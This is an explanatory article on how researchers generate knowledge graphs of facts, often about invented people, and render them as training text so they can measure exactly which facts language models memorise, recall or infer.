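# Training Language Models on Text Generated from Knowledge Graphs to Control What They Have Seen

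## Why researchers write the training text themselves

Researchers train language models on text generated from knowledge graphs to study how the models acquire, lose and infer facts. A researcher draws up a list of facts, often about invented people, turns the list into text, trains a model on that text and then asks the model questions. Because the researcher wrote the text, they can check every answer against a complete list of what the text contained. Nobody outside the companies that develop commercial chatbots has such a list for the models behind them. These companies train their models on a huge number of web pages and other documents and rarely disclose everything they used.

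A language model computes probabilities for text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training text. The error, called the loss, is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text contains "Ada is the mother of Ben". If the model gives "Ben" a probability of 1 in 100 after "Ada is the mother of", the loss at that point is about 4.6. If the probability is 9 in 10, the loss is about 0.1. Some models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, are instead trained to fill in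 a blank anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. In both kinds of training, the sentence is not labelled as a fact. The model gets better at predicting "Ben", but a separate test is needed to find out whether it has learned anything about Ada.

### A family of five as a graph

For that test, a researcher needs facts that a program can count and look up. Each fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ada, mother of, Ben). A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places and things) and whose labelled links are the relations between them.

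In an example family of five, Ada, who comes from Porto, has two children, Ben and Cleo. Ben is married to Dina and has a son, Eli.

| Triple | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| (Ada, born in, Porto) | atomic | no other fact implies it |
| (Ada, mother of, Ben) | atomic | no other fact implies it |
| (Ada, mother of, Cleo) | atomic | no other fact implies it |
| (Ben, father of, Eli) | atomic | no other fact implies it |
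| (Ben, married to, Dina) | atomic | taken as given |
| (Dina, married to, Ben) | deducible | marriage runs both ways |
| (Ben, child of, Ada) | deducible | "child of" reverses "mother of" |
| (Ada, grandmother of, Eli) | deducible | Ada is the mother of Eli's father |

The terms in the middle column come from *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). A triple is deducible if a rule of the graph yields it from other triples, and atomic otherwise. The classification depends partly on the researcher. For example, each of the two marriage triples follows from the other, so the researcher has to choose one as the starting point.

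The distinction matters because a model can state an atomic fact reliably only if it has stored it. It can't infer Porto from the family relationships. But it could have stored "Ada is Eli's grandmother" as a sentence or worked it out from two other facts. Researchers call each link followed in the graph a hop, so "Who is the mother of Eli's father?" is a two-hop question because it needs two facts connected by Ben, whom the question does not name.

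Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, count a model as knowing a triple if it can fill in the object in a sentence that expresses it, for example "Florence" in "Dante was born in ___". They used one hand-written sentence per relation and treated their scores as a lower bound, because a different wording might have drawn out more. This test can also overestimate what a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" word for word from a biography and still fail on the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?". A model that can only recite the sentence has memorised it in the narrow sense. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, therefore reserve the word "knowledge" for information that a model has stored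 independently of the form in which the training text gave it.

### What an answer leaves open

Even with a definition, a single answer is hard to interpret. When Petroni and colleagues gave the larger version of BERT the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", its top choice was Rome, with Florence, the correct answer, a close second. The answer alone doesn't show why the model ranked Rome first.

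*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) lists three explanations for a wrong answer. The model may never have trained on the fact, may have trained on it without memorising it, or may have memorised a falsehood in the training text. In Conti's case a missing fact is unlikely, since the question came from a collection of facts matched to Wikipedia sentences, and BERT's training text included Wikipedia. But the answer "Rome" doesn't show whether BERT failed to memorise the right city or memorised the wrong one from another page. Anyone who wants to correct the error needs to know the cause, because extra text about Conti would help if the fact was missing from the training text, but might do very little if the model was too small to memorise everything it had trained on.

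Fill-in tests can mark acceptable answers wrong. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (Agarwal, Ge and colleagues, 2020) examines one model's errors on the same kind of test. The model lost a point for calling Konstantin Mereschkowski a botanist because the answer key listed only "biologist". For "X was born in ___", the expected answer was sometimes a year and sometimes a place.

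A right answer is also ambiguous, though this is harder to notice. The model may have recalled a sentence or inferred the fact from other facts. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, ran into this problem when they tested whether BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had learned that "is the capital of" and "'s capital is" are the same relation read in opposite directions. In the more consistent of the two models, 59 completions agreed with the rule, all of them correct, and one did not. But a Google search returned 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". A model that had seen both sentences in training would not need the rule to complete them.

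Search counts for the live web are only a rough proxy for what was in the two models' training text, but another pair of relations in the same test gives the suspicion some support. For "larger than" and "smaller than" between countries, 54 completions agreed with the rule and 99 contradicted it, and encyclopedias seldom say which countries are smaller than others. That pattern fits recall better than inference, but it doesn't show which of the two produced any single answer. Kassner and colleagues gave the "ultimate futility" of the exercise as their reason for turning to synthetic data.

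Researchers write the training text themselves because it is hard to work out which facts a model has seen in natural text. Sometimes the text isn't available. Petroni and colleagues wanted to know how often each name appeared in BERT's training data, but they couldn't get the original corpus and had to assemble a substitute from the same sources. Even when researchers have the text, searching it is unreliable because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, observe that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or just "the team". Adding nicknames to the search brings in passages about the city of Buffalo. In their tests, as few as 27% of the passages that string search returned were relevant, so they annotated a natural corpus by entity instead. Varied wording also makes it hard to delete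 a fact from the text and retrain the model. Allen-Zhu and Li note that someone could remove every copy of the question about Lincoln's birthplace and still leave in "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", a French version, or a garbled one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, consider it nearly impossible to estimate how much exposure a model has had to a given fact, even when its developers release the data.

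The family graph mostly removes this difficulty. Suppose a model trained only on sentences about the five people answers "Dina" when asked who Eli's father is. The researcher can look up the correct triple, see that the text stated it twelve times and never named Dina as the father, and conclude that the model failed to memorise or retrieve it. Suppose instead that the model names Eli as Ada's grandson. If the researcher left every sentence about this family's grandparents and grandchildren out of the text, the model can't have recalled the answer, but it could have guessed it because the graph has only five people. Real studies use far more entities partly for that reason. Scoring is also simple. Hron and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it matches none of the objects that the training set lists for that subject and relation. This measures agreement with the training set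 rather than truth, so a model that repeats a mistake in the graph is scored as correct.

### From questioning finished models to writing the corpus

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with probing, or questioning a model after it has been trained. Petroni and colleagues set the pattern for probing in 2019, when they converted tens of thousands of triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences. The larger BERT model ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in their main collection, and for 74.5% of those where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals. This was impressive for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions, but Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding the sentences.

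A year later, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from random weights on only triples made of artificial strings. They presented it as the first study of the causal relation between the facts in the training text and the facts a model learns. For each rule, they kept some deducible facts out of training and tested the model on them.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li used text closer to prose than strings of artificial names. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained models on all the biographies, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had seen no questions about the people in the second half, so a right answer had to come from the biography. The underlying graph is simple. People link to cities and employers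 but never to one another, and almost every fact is atomic except the city of work, which follows from the employer.

In 2024, Hron and colleagues instead used a real graph, Google's Knowledge Graph, as the entire corpus. The full version had more than 550 million triples. They hoped that models trained on a graph with the structure of real information would make errors similar to those of ordinary models. Researchers can still control what a model has seen when the facts are real, as long as it starts from random weights and trains only on this corpus.

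Since 2025 the approach has spread, and researchers now choose the graph to suit the question. Zucchet and colleagues adapted the biographies to follow learning step by step, and valued them because no fact can be inferred from another, which separates recall from reasoning. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses a pool of names large enough for 160 million different people, so researchers can increase the number of facts almost at will. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses conflicting biographies for 1,000 invented people and consistent ones for another 1,000. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch on generated family relations such as father and son, partly because uncontrolled web text makes it hard to tell logical generalisation from memorisation. In *Learning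 Rules, Memorizing Facts* (October 2026), Xu, Guo and colleagues used controlled relational data to examine how learning rules and storing atomic facts compete for a model's limited capacity.

Some researchers start with finished models instead of random weights. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned such models, or trained them further, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses a dataset created for a similar reason: a finished model may already have been trained on most real facts, so only invented ones are reliably new to it. Fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch and starts from a model that can already read and write, but the researcher can list only the invented facts, and the rest of what the model has learned remains as unclear as before.

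### Controlling what a model knows and improving it

People also turn knowledge graphs into training text for a different purpose, to make models better informed. The best-known case is the corpus that Agarwal and colleagues made from all of English Wikidata, the public graph that accompanies Wikipedia. The corpus renders about 45 million triples as some 18 million sentences. In *KELM*, a Google Research blog post, Shakeri and Agarwal (2021) explain that natural text covers only part of what there is to know and often buries it in wordy sentences, whereas graphs draw on more trusted sources and are edited by people.

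Agarwal and colleagues converted knowledge-graph triples into sentences and added them to the documents that REALM, a model that looks up passages before answering, could search. Its accuracy rose from 38.8% to 41.5% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 67.4% to 80.3% on a set of fill-in questions about births and deaths. Adding the raw triples instead helped less. But REALM had also been trained on news articles and could still search Wikipedia, so no one could have listed every fact it had been exposed to.

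A controlled study also needs text that follows the triples more strictly than a corpus meant to inform a model does. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to write 18 million sentences, and an early version of it added unsupported details. Given only the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, a professional wrestler, it wrote that he was an Albanian actor. Further training and a filter reduced such errors, and human raters gave a sample of the final text an average of 4.36 out of 5 for fidelity to the triples. That is good enough for informing a model. In a controlled study, though, even one made-up occupation adds a fact that isn't on the researcher's list, and a model that learns it will appear to hallucinate.

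Writing the text also lets researchers choose what to leave out. Agarwal and colleagues mention as a limitation that their sentences never combine two links in the graph. If X has a child Y, and Y has a child Z, no sentence says that Z is a grandchild of X. They suggest generating such sentences in future, but a researcher testing whether a model can combine facts would deliberately omit them.

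## Generating the graph of facts

How a researcher makes the graph limits how much a right answer can prove. If a program draws every fact at random, a model has almost no chance of guessing one it hasn't seen, but the graph doesn't look much like the real world. If the researcher copies a real graph, the pattern of links is realistic, but a model can guess many of the facts from others. Most generators fall in between.

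### Independent attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li used the simplest kind of generator for their invented biographies, a dataset they call bioS. For each of 100,000 people, a program does the following:

1. It draws a first, middle and last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, and draws again if someone already has that full name.
2. It draws a birth year from 1900 to 2099, a month, and a day from 1 to 28.
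3. It draws one of 200 US cities as the birthplace, one of 300 US universities, one of 100 fields of study and one of 263 employers.
4. It looks up where the employer has its headquarters and records that city as the place of work.

Apart from the place of work, each draw is uniform and independent of the others. Someone's university therefore gives no information about their birthplace, and a model that wasn't trained on the birthplace has about a 1 in 200 chance of naming it. The work city is easier to guess, since 13.7% of the employers have their headquarters in New York. A model that always answers "New York" will be right about that often, and a model that has learned the person's employer could be right every time.

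Independent draws also produce some implausible biographies. Alondra Bennett Rooney was born in 1909 and studied data science. Carlos Jameson Stokes has a birth year of 2088 but has already worked for United Airlines. Allen-Zhu and Li did no fact-checking because their models started from random weights and had no prior knowledge for the biographies to contradict. Other versions of the dataset avoid some of the real names. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses invented cities and companies, such as Amyville, GA, and a firm called Bell, Ramos and Romero.

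bioS has no links between people, so it can't be used to generate questions about someone's friend or mother. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) adds relations such as friend and enemy, so a question can ask for the birthday of X's friend's enemy. The graph in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) has 39 relations, including eight symmetric ones, such as spouse, and eight inverse pairs, such as child and parent. These additions make the facts somewhat less independent, since anyone who knows that Ben is Dina's spouse also knows who Ben's spouse is.

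Zhu and colleagues keep links of this kind inside many tiny graphs. Each training graph has seven triples about people. The people's names come from three pools of 100 invented words, which allow a million full names. To give a model more examples of "father of" and "son of", they generate more graphs.

### Random links between entities

Longer chains need a graph in which the object of one fact is the subject of others. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built one from 200 relations and a set of entities, 2,000 in one of their main experiments. For each entity, a program drew 20 different relations and linked each one to another entity at random, which gave 40,000 atomic facts. Because no entity has the same relation twice, each question about a subject and a relation has exactly one answer.

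The program then deduced further facts with a single rule:

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

Here h is the entity at the head of the chain, b is the one in the middle and t is the one at the end. From (Ada, mother of, Ben) and (Ben, married to, Dina), the rule yields (Ada, mother of, married to, Dina). Each entity starts 20 × 20 = 400 such chains, so 2,000 entities have 800,000 of them, or 20 for every atomic fact. A researcher can therefore vary the number of deduced facts in the training text over a wide range. Wang, Yue and colleagues first set aside a random 5% of the atomic facts and combined them only with one another, so that they could later test a model on chains of facts it had been trained on only individually.

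This graph has no hubs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) charts the links in a graph of the same size. Every entity has exactly 20 outgoing links, and the number of entities linking to it follows a bell curve centred on about 20. With objects drawn at random, the standard deviation should be about 4.5, so an entity with 40 incoming links would be unusual. In a graph of real-world facts, far more links point to the United States than to a village in Portugal.

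Random links can also make the end of a long chain predictable. When a relation assigns objects at random, several entities may share one object while others are never the object. Each further step can merge more chains, until the last few relations nearly determine the answer wherever the chain began. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that models sometimes used this shortcut instead of following every link. The remedy was to make each of 10 relations a random shuffle of all 200 entities, so that every entity is the object of each relation exactly once. Two chains that start at different entities and follow the same relations then never merge.

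### Graphs grown under rules

In the graph of Wang, Yue and colleagues, a deduced fact always contains the names of both relations in the chain. Ordinary facts are less explicit. "Grandmother of" is a relation with its own name, and a model has to work out from examples which pairs of links it stands for. Wang, Tan and colleagues wrote a generator for facts like this. It works in six steps:

1. **Rules.** The program draws random rules, each of which infers one relation from a chain of two to four others. The mother of someone's father is their grandmother, for example. It rejects any rule that would make a relation depend on itself, even indirectly.
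2. **Node types.** Each position in a rule becomes a type of entity that can have only certain links. In the grandmother rule, Ada's type can have outgoing "mother of" and "grandmother of" links. Ben's can have an incoming "mother of" and an outgoing "father of". If two rules share a relation, the program also creates types that combine their links.
3. **Seed graph.** The program gives each rule a fresh set of entities and adds the links in the chain along with the conclusion.
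4. **Growth.** It adds new entities one at a time. Each gets a random type and several links that suit the type. The program chooses the other end of each link by preferential attachment, which favours entities that already have many links.
5. **Deductions.** After every batch of new entities, the program searches the graph for facts that the rules imply and adds them. Later entities can attach to these links too.
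6. **Subsampling.** It discards triples until the training set has the chosen size and the chosen share of deducible facts. It also holds out deducible triples for testing, and checks that each one still follows from the training set.

Preferential attachment, which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described in 1999, produces the hubs. For a new link with relation r, the probability of choosing entity v is

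P(v | r) = k_r(v) / Σ_u k_r(u)

where k_r(v) is the number of links of that relation that v already has, and the sum runs over all entities u. If nine people in the graph were born in Porto and one in Faro, the next person has a 90% chance of being born in Porto, which makes Porto still more likely for the person after that. The usual outcome is a power law, with many entities that have few links and a few that have very many.

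In most of their experiments, Wang, Tan and colleagues used 10,000 entities, 100 relations, 50 rules and 100,000 training triples, half of them deducible. They could change one setting at a time, for example cutting the number of rules to 5 or raising the deducible share to 90%, which nobody can do with a real graph. This control requires a more complicated generator, and two defaults in the published code are worth checking before reusing it. Preferential attachment is off unless the user turns it on. The search for deductions follows each matching link with a probability of 0.2, so it misses some facts that the rules imply, and a few deducible triples could be labeled "atomic".

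These steps can give an entity two birthplaces. That doesn't matter when entities and relations are random numbers, as they are in this study, but it does when the relations have familiar names. Generators for family relations therefore build in some consistency. *CLUTRR* (2019) first creates parent and child links, then applies kinship rules repeatedly to fill in grandparents and other relatives. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) adds parents and children to family trees within set limits, such as a maximum number of offspring, and chooses birth dates that fit the tree. It draws friendships at random, with the same probability for every pair of people. The facts and rules go into a program written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program can list every correct answer to a question such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?". *PhantomWiki* uses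 the result to test already trained models on documents the models can read or search, but the same graph could supply training text.

For graphs that aren't about families, *PyGraft* (2023) is a general tool. It generates a schema of the graph's classes and relations, fills it with entities, and runs a logical reasoner to check for contradictions.

Consistency makes facts easier to guess. If Ada was born in 1950, her son Ben can't have been born in 1940 and was quite likely born in the 1970s. A model that has never seen Ben's birth date has a better chance of guessing it than it would in bioS, and a researcher who wants to measure recall has to allow for such guesses.

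### Samples of real graphs

A real graph has hubs and mostly consistent facts, but it also has unplanned redundancy. FB15K-237, a sample of the public knowledge graph Freebase, was created because its predecessor, FB15K, had this problem. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), FB15K's creators selected entities that had more than 100 mentions in Freebase and also appeared in a database called Wikilinks, then extracted the facts about them. But Freebase often records a link in both directions, such as from a film to its director and from the director to the film. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) found that for 70.3% of FB15K's test triples, the reverse triple was in the training set, so a program could get most of the test right just by reversing training facts.

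In 2015, Toutanova and Chen made FB15K-237 to fix this. They took the 401 largest relations and removed those that were equivalent to or the inverse of others. They also ensured that no two entities directly linked in the training set were also directly linked in the test set. *CoDEx* (2020) gives the size of FB15K-237 as 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. That is about 21 facts per entity, almost the same average as in the random graph of Wang, Yue and colleagues, but the two graphs differ in how unevenly the links are spread.

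Hron and colleagues used Google's Knowledge Graph at full size and in samples of 10% and 1%, the smallest with about 6.5 million triples. They dropped every combination of subject and relation with more than 20 objects, since some had hundreds and would have complicated the scoring. They also kept all the facts about each subject together, in either the training or the test data, because a model could otherwise infer a test fact from a training fact, such as a person's age from their date of birth.

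Even so, their best models were right on up to about half of the facts they had never trained on. In bioS, a model would get an unseen birthplace right about 0.5% of the time. Some of their models' right answers may be sound inferences and others lucky guesses based on what is common, but a real graph has no complete list of rules for distinguishing the two. This is the main argument for rule-grown graphs, where the researcher wrote the rules. The counterargument is that researchers can only write rules they have thought of, while a real graph contains regularities that nobody would have put into a generator.

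Real names are another source of clues. A model trained from random weights starts with no information about Toronto, but it can still use the word that "University of Toronto" and "Toronto" share. Wang, Tan and colleagues tried FB15K-237 with and without such clues, writing its triples as sentences generated by GPT-4, as sentences built from templates, and as bare numbers. In the numeric version, the film *American History X* and its genre on Netflix became (1254, 22, 765). The numbers gave the clearest relationship between model size and accuracy, probably because they carry no information of their own, and the rest of the study used them.

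### A real graph's structure with invented names

Numbers can identify the entities if a model only has to learn triples, but a model that already reads English needs names. Because it may already know the real names, some researchers keep the links of a real graph and rename the entities.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, started from a graph based on Wikidata. They asked GPT-4o-mini for fictional country names and assigned them at random to the real countries. They then moved outwards through the graph, renaming each entity they reached. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini the new names of its neighbours and a random starting letter, and asked for a name that fitted. In the renamed graph, for example, someone called Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss.

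*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) follows stricter rules. It replaces each name with another of the same type, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Names that derive from other names change with them, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. It also alters dates. The resulting graph has 161,000 facts and keeps the hubs of the original.

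Renaming everything at once keeps the facts consistent, which is hard when changing them one by one. Gong and colleagues give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also mean removing any suggestion in Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787. But renaming leaves many clues to the facts in place. A model can guess that the University of Metrovale is in Metrovale, just as it could guess that the University of Toronto is in Toronto. Gu and colleagues want to keep these clues because they compare the real and renamed versions, which need to be equally hard in every other respect. The clues would be a flaw in a test of pure recall. The method of Abreu and colleagues could have a similar effect, since GPT-4o-mini was given the names of an entity's neighbours when it chose the new name.

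The main graphs differ a good deal in size and density:

| Graph | Entities | Relations | Facts | Facts per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioS | 100,000 people | 6 | 600,000 | 6 per person |
| Random links | 2,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 20 |
| Grown under rules | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| FB15K-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 310,116 | 21 |
| Wikidata structure, names by GPT-4o-mini | about 25,000 | 39 | about 54,500 | 2.2 |

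### Counting the information in a graph

When a program draws facts from known lists, a researcher can calculate how much there is to learn. A uniform choice among n options carries log₂ n bits of information, so a choice between two options carries 1 bit and a choice among eight carries 3. For independent choices, the bits add up. One person in bioS has:

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
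| Birth date | 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Work city | set by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 46.59 |

Allen-Zhu and Li, in a 2024 follow-up, arrive at 47.6 bits because they also count a random choice between two pronouns.

The work city adds no information for each person because the employer determines it. Someone who has learned that Meta is in Menlo Park doesn't need to learn it again for each Meta employee. The list of headquarters has to be learned once, which takes at most about 2,100 bits because there are at most 263 cities to choose from. That is 0.02 bits per person in a population of 100,000. Drawing the work city independently from the 200 birth cities would instead have added 7.64 bits per person.

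Names add to the total because a model also has to learn which people exist. The three lists allow N₀ = 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million full names, of which the dataset uses N. Picking one name out of 160 million takes about 27.3 bits. But the order of the people doesn't matter, which saves roughly log₂ N bits per name, so Allen-Zhu and Li put the cost of all the names at

N × log₂(N₀ / N)

For 100,000 people, this comes to 10.6 bits per person. For 10 million, it falls to 4 bits, because one in every 16 possible names is in use and learning which ones are gives less information per name. The exact count is about 1.4 bits per person higher because the approximation leaves out a term. Adding 47.6 bits of attributes to the 10.6 bits for each person gives a total of about 5.8 million bits, or roughly 730 kilobytes, for a population of 100,000. Allen-Zhu and Li use totals like this to calculate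 how many bits a model can store per parameter.

This total takes the lists of cities, universities and so on as given. For another dataset, bioD, Allen-Zhu and Li count the lists as well. Each person in bioD has K attributes with names like "ID 7", and each value consists of C pieces. Every piece comes from a list of D random strings, each L tokens long, from a vocabulary of T tokens. The total is approximately

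N log₂(N₀ / N) + N K C log₂ D + K D log₂(Tᴸ / D)

The first term covers the names, the second covers the values, and the third covers the lists. The third doesn't depend on N, so its share shrinks as the population grows.

The same arithmetic works for the random graph of Wang, Yue and colleagues. Choosing 20 of 200 relations takes about 90 bits per entity, and choosing 20 objects from 2,000 entities takes about 219, so the whole graph holds about 620,000 bits, or 15.5 per atomic fact. The 800,000 two-link facts add nothing beyond the rule itself, for the same reason that the work city adds nothing in bioS. Constraints on the links also reduce the total. In the graph made of shuffles, a fact carries about 6.2 bits on average, compared with 7.6 for a free choice among 200 entities, because fewer objects are left as the program works through a shuffle.

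We can't do such a calculation for a real graph, because nobody knows the process that generated it. Wang, Tan and colleagues instead measure a graph's complexity by how unpredictable a random walk along its links would be. For FB15K-237, a simple code needs about 21.7 bits per triple to name the relation and object once the subject is known. A code that used the graph's hubs and regularities would need fewer bits, but nobody has a complete list of the regularities.

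## Turning the graph into text

A language model trains on strings, so a researcher who has built a graph still has to decide how to write each triple as text. This step, called rendering, determines what the model has to learn besides the facts. It can also determine whether the model is able to use the facts afterwards.

Researchers mostly choose between marked triples, random identifiers, sentence templates and prose from another language model. Here are two facts from the family graph in three of these forms:

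| Rendering | (Ada, mother of, Ben) | (Ben, married to, Dina) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked triple | SUBJECT Ada RELATION mother of OBJECT Ben | SUBJECT Ben RELATION married to OBJECT Dina |
| Random identifiers | 4071 12 885 | 885 31 2290 |
| Template | Ada is the mother of Ben. | Ben is married to Dina. |

Prose usually combines several facts. Given all five atomic facts about the family, a language model might write:

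> Born in Porto, Ada worked as a teacher. Her son Ben married Dina and became the father of Eli, Ada's grandson.

### What each rendering adds

Hron and colleagues trained on marked triples. The capitals in the table stand for special tokens, which the researcher adds to the vocabulary to show where each part of a triple begins. Apart from the facts, a model only has to learn the order of the markers and the tokens that make up each name. Hron and colleagues consider this easier than learning from ordinary text because the model can ignore grammar and differences in phrasing, but also harder because learning one triple hardly helps with another unless the two share an entity or a relation. The researcher knows exactly which facts are in the text, but the test question is the first part of a training string, with the object missing, so a model that can only reproduce training strings will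 pass.

Marked triples still contain the clues in real names. Wang, Tan and colleagues removed these clues by replacing the names with random numbers, which they split into digits. The model has to learn that the digits 8, 8, 5 together stand for Ben, and that 885 has no more in common with 886 than with any other number. Such a model can't answer questions in English, so the researchers gave it the numbers for a subject and a relation and checked which of ten possible objects it assigned the highest probability.

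The researchers chose numbers after comparing them with two English renderings of FB15K-237. In all three versions, accuracy on unseen triples stopped rising beyond a certain model size, and with long training the larger models got worse. But the curves for the two English versions were noisy. With numbers, the best loss that any model reached varied little between runs, and the size of the smallest model that could reach it stabilized as training got longer. They wanted to study that smallest size. Their proof that it grows in proportion to the graph's complexity also assumes random identifiers, because meaningful names could let a model store facts about several entities together.

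Besides the clues in the names, GPT-4's wording may have added to the noise. For the triple that lists *American History X* under drama films on Netflix, it wrote a sentence that sounds as if one film contains another: "The drama film includes 'American History X' as one of its Netflix genre titles."

Templates avoid such surprises because a person can read every one in advance. A model trained on them has to separate the names from the fixed words. If a relation has several templates, the model also has to learn that "was born in" and "originated from" mean the same thing. One of the birth-city templates that Allen-Zhu and Li used is "She spent her early years in", which strictly expresses a different fact. This does no harm as long as the corpus uses the phrase only for birthplaces, since a model that starts from random weights has learned no English from other text. The more serious risk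 with templates is too little variety.

### A memorised fact that no question can reach

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much variety matters. Each of their invented biographies has one sentence per attribute, and a program generated each sentence from one of about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has a single biography, and the sentences always come in the same order, from birth date to city of work.

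They trained a model with 124 million parameters for 540 passes over these biographies. It memorised them almost perfectly, predicting the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the text before it. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and could get it close to perfect accuracy on those questions. On the other half, whose biographies it had memorised just as well, it answered only 9.7% of the questions exactly right. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, of which it got 33% right.

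More repetition didn't help, and neither did a bigger model. One with 682 million parameters that had trained on every biography 1,350 times still failed. But changing the biographies made a large difference, with the same model and training settings:

| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on the people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
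| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6% |

Writing each biography's sentences in five random orders raised accuracy more than wording them five different ways in a fixed order. Repeating the person's full name in place of "she" also helped, and translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

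A single random order did worse than the fixed one, probably because of the birth dates. The fixed order always puts the birth date straight after the name, while a random order does so for only one person in six. Birth dates contributed 5.5 points to the 9.7% average, so losing most of those points would account for the drop.

To explain the results, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to extract one piece of information from the numbers inside the model. They ran biographies through the trained model and applied the probes at six points, each just before an attribute. If the model had linked the employer to the person's name, a probe should find the employer at the earliest point. With a single biography per person, the probes identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Accuracy was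 nearly 100% from the earliest point when each person had five reworded and reordered biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model trained on single biographies had stored the wrong association, something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT works for Meta". This is enough to recite the biography, but a question gives only the name, and the model has no direct link from the name to the employer. Fine-tuning on questions about other people teaches it how to answer a question but doesn't supply that link. When the sentences change order, the name is the only detail that always comes before the employer, which encourages the model to connect the two.

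Another version of the dataset supports this account. In it, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the field of study, and the employer before the city of work, while everything else varied. The probes recovered the birth city much more often after the birth date had appeared in the text, and the other two pairs showed the same pattern.

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography. The model may therefore learn a general way of storing facts under names and apply it to those people too.

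The timing of the questions matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, a model trained on one biography per person reached 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half. It first learned answers from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test. A model may therefore contain a fact even when it scores low after fine-tuning, because the way the researcher presented the fact may have made it impossible to extract.

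### How many contexts a fact needs

The difference between two English biographies is hard to measure, so *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaces English with synthetic sequences whose differences can be measured. Its facts are 100 pairs of arbitrary tokens. Its 10 "templates" are random processes that produce strings from three filler tokens, where each filler token depends only on the one before it. Every training sequence is 50 tokens long and contains one fact. Templates can differ in their filler patterns, where they place the fact, or both.

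Behnia and colleagues varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared from one to nine, while keeping its total number of exposures roughly constant. They then gave a small four-layer model the first half of each test sequence and had it complete the rest. Some test sequences used a template that had contained the same fact during training, and others used a template that had contained only other facts.

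In familiar templates, the model eventually recalled every fact, though it usually took longer when the facts had appeared in many templates. In new templates, it often failed to recall facts that had appeared in only one or two templates, and further training didn't fix this. When all templates placed the fact in the same positions, however, low variety only slightly delayed recall. *Facts in Stats* (2026 conference version) attributes the failures to the model tying facts to the few contexts in which it had seen them.

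Too much variety can slow learning, however. After about 3,000 training steps, facts written in an intermediate number of templates did best. By 16,000 steps, the facts with the most variety had caught up. Allen-Zhu and Li trained for hundreds of passes, which may be why they saw accuracy keep rising as they added variety.

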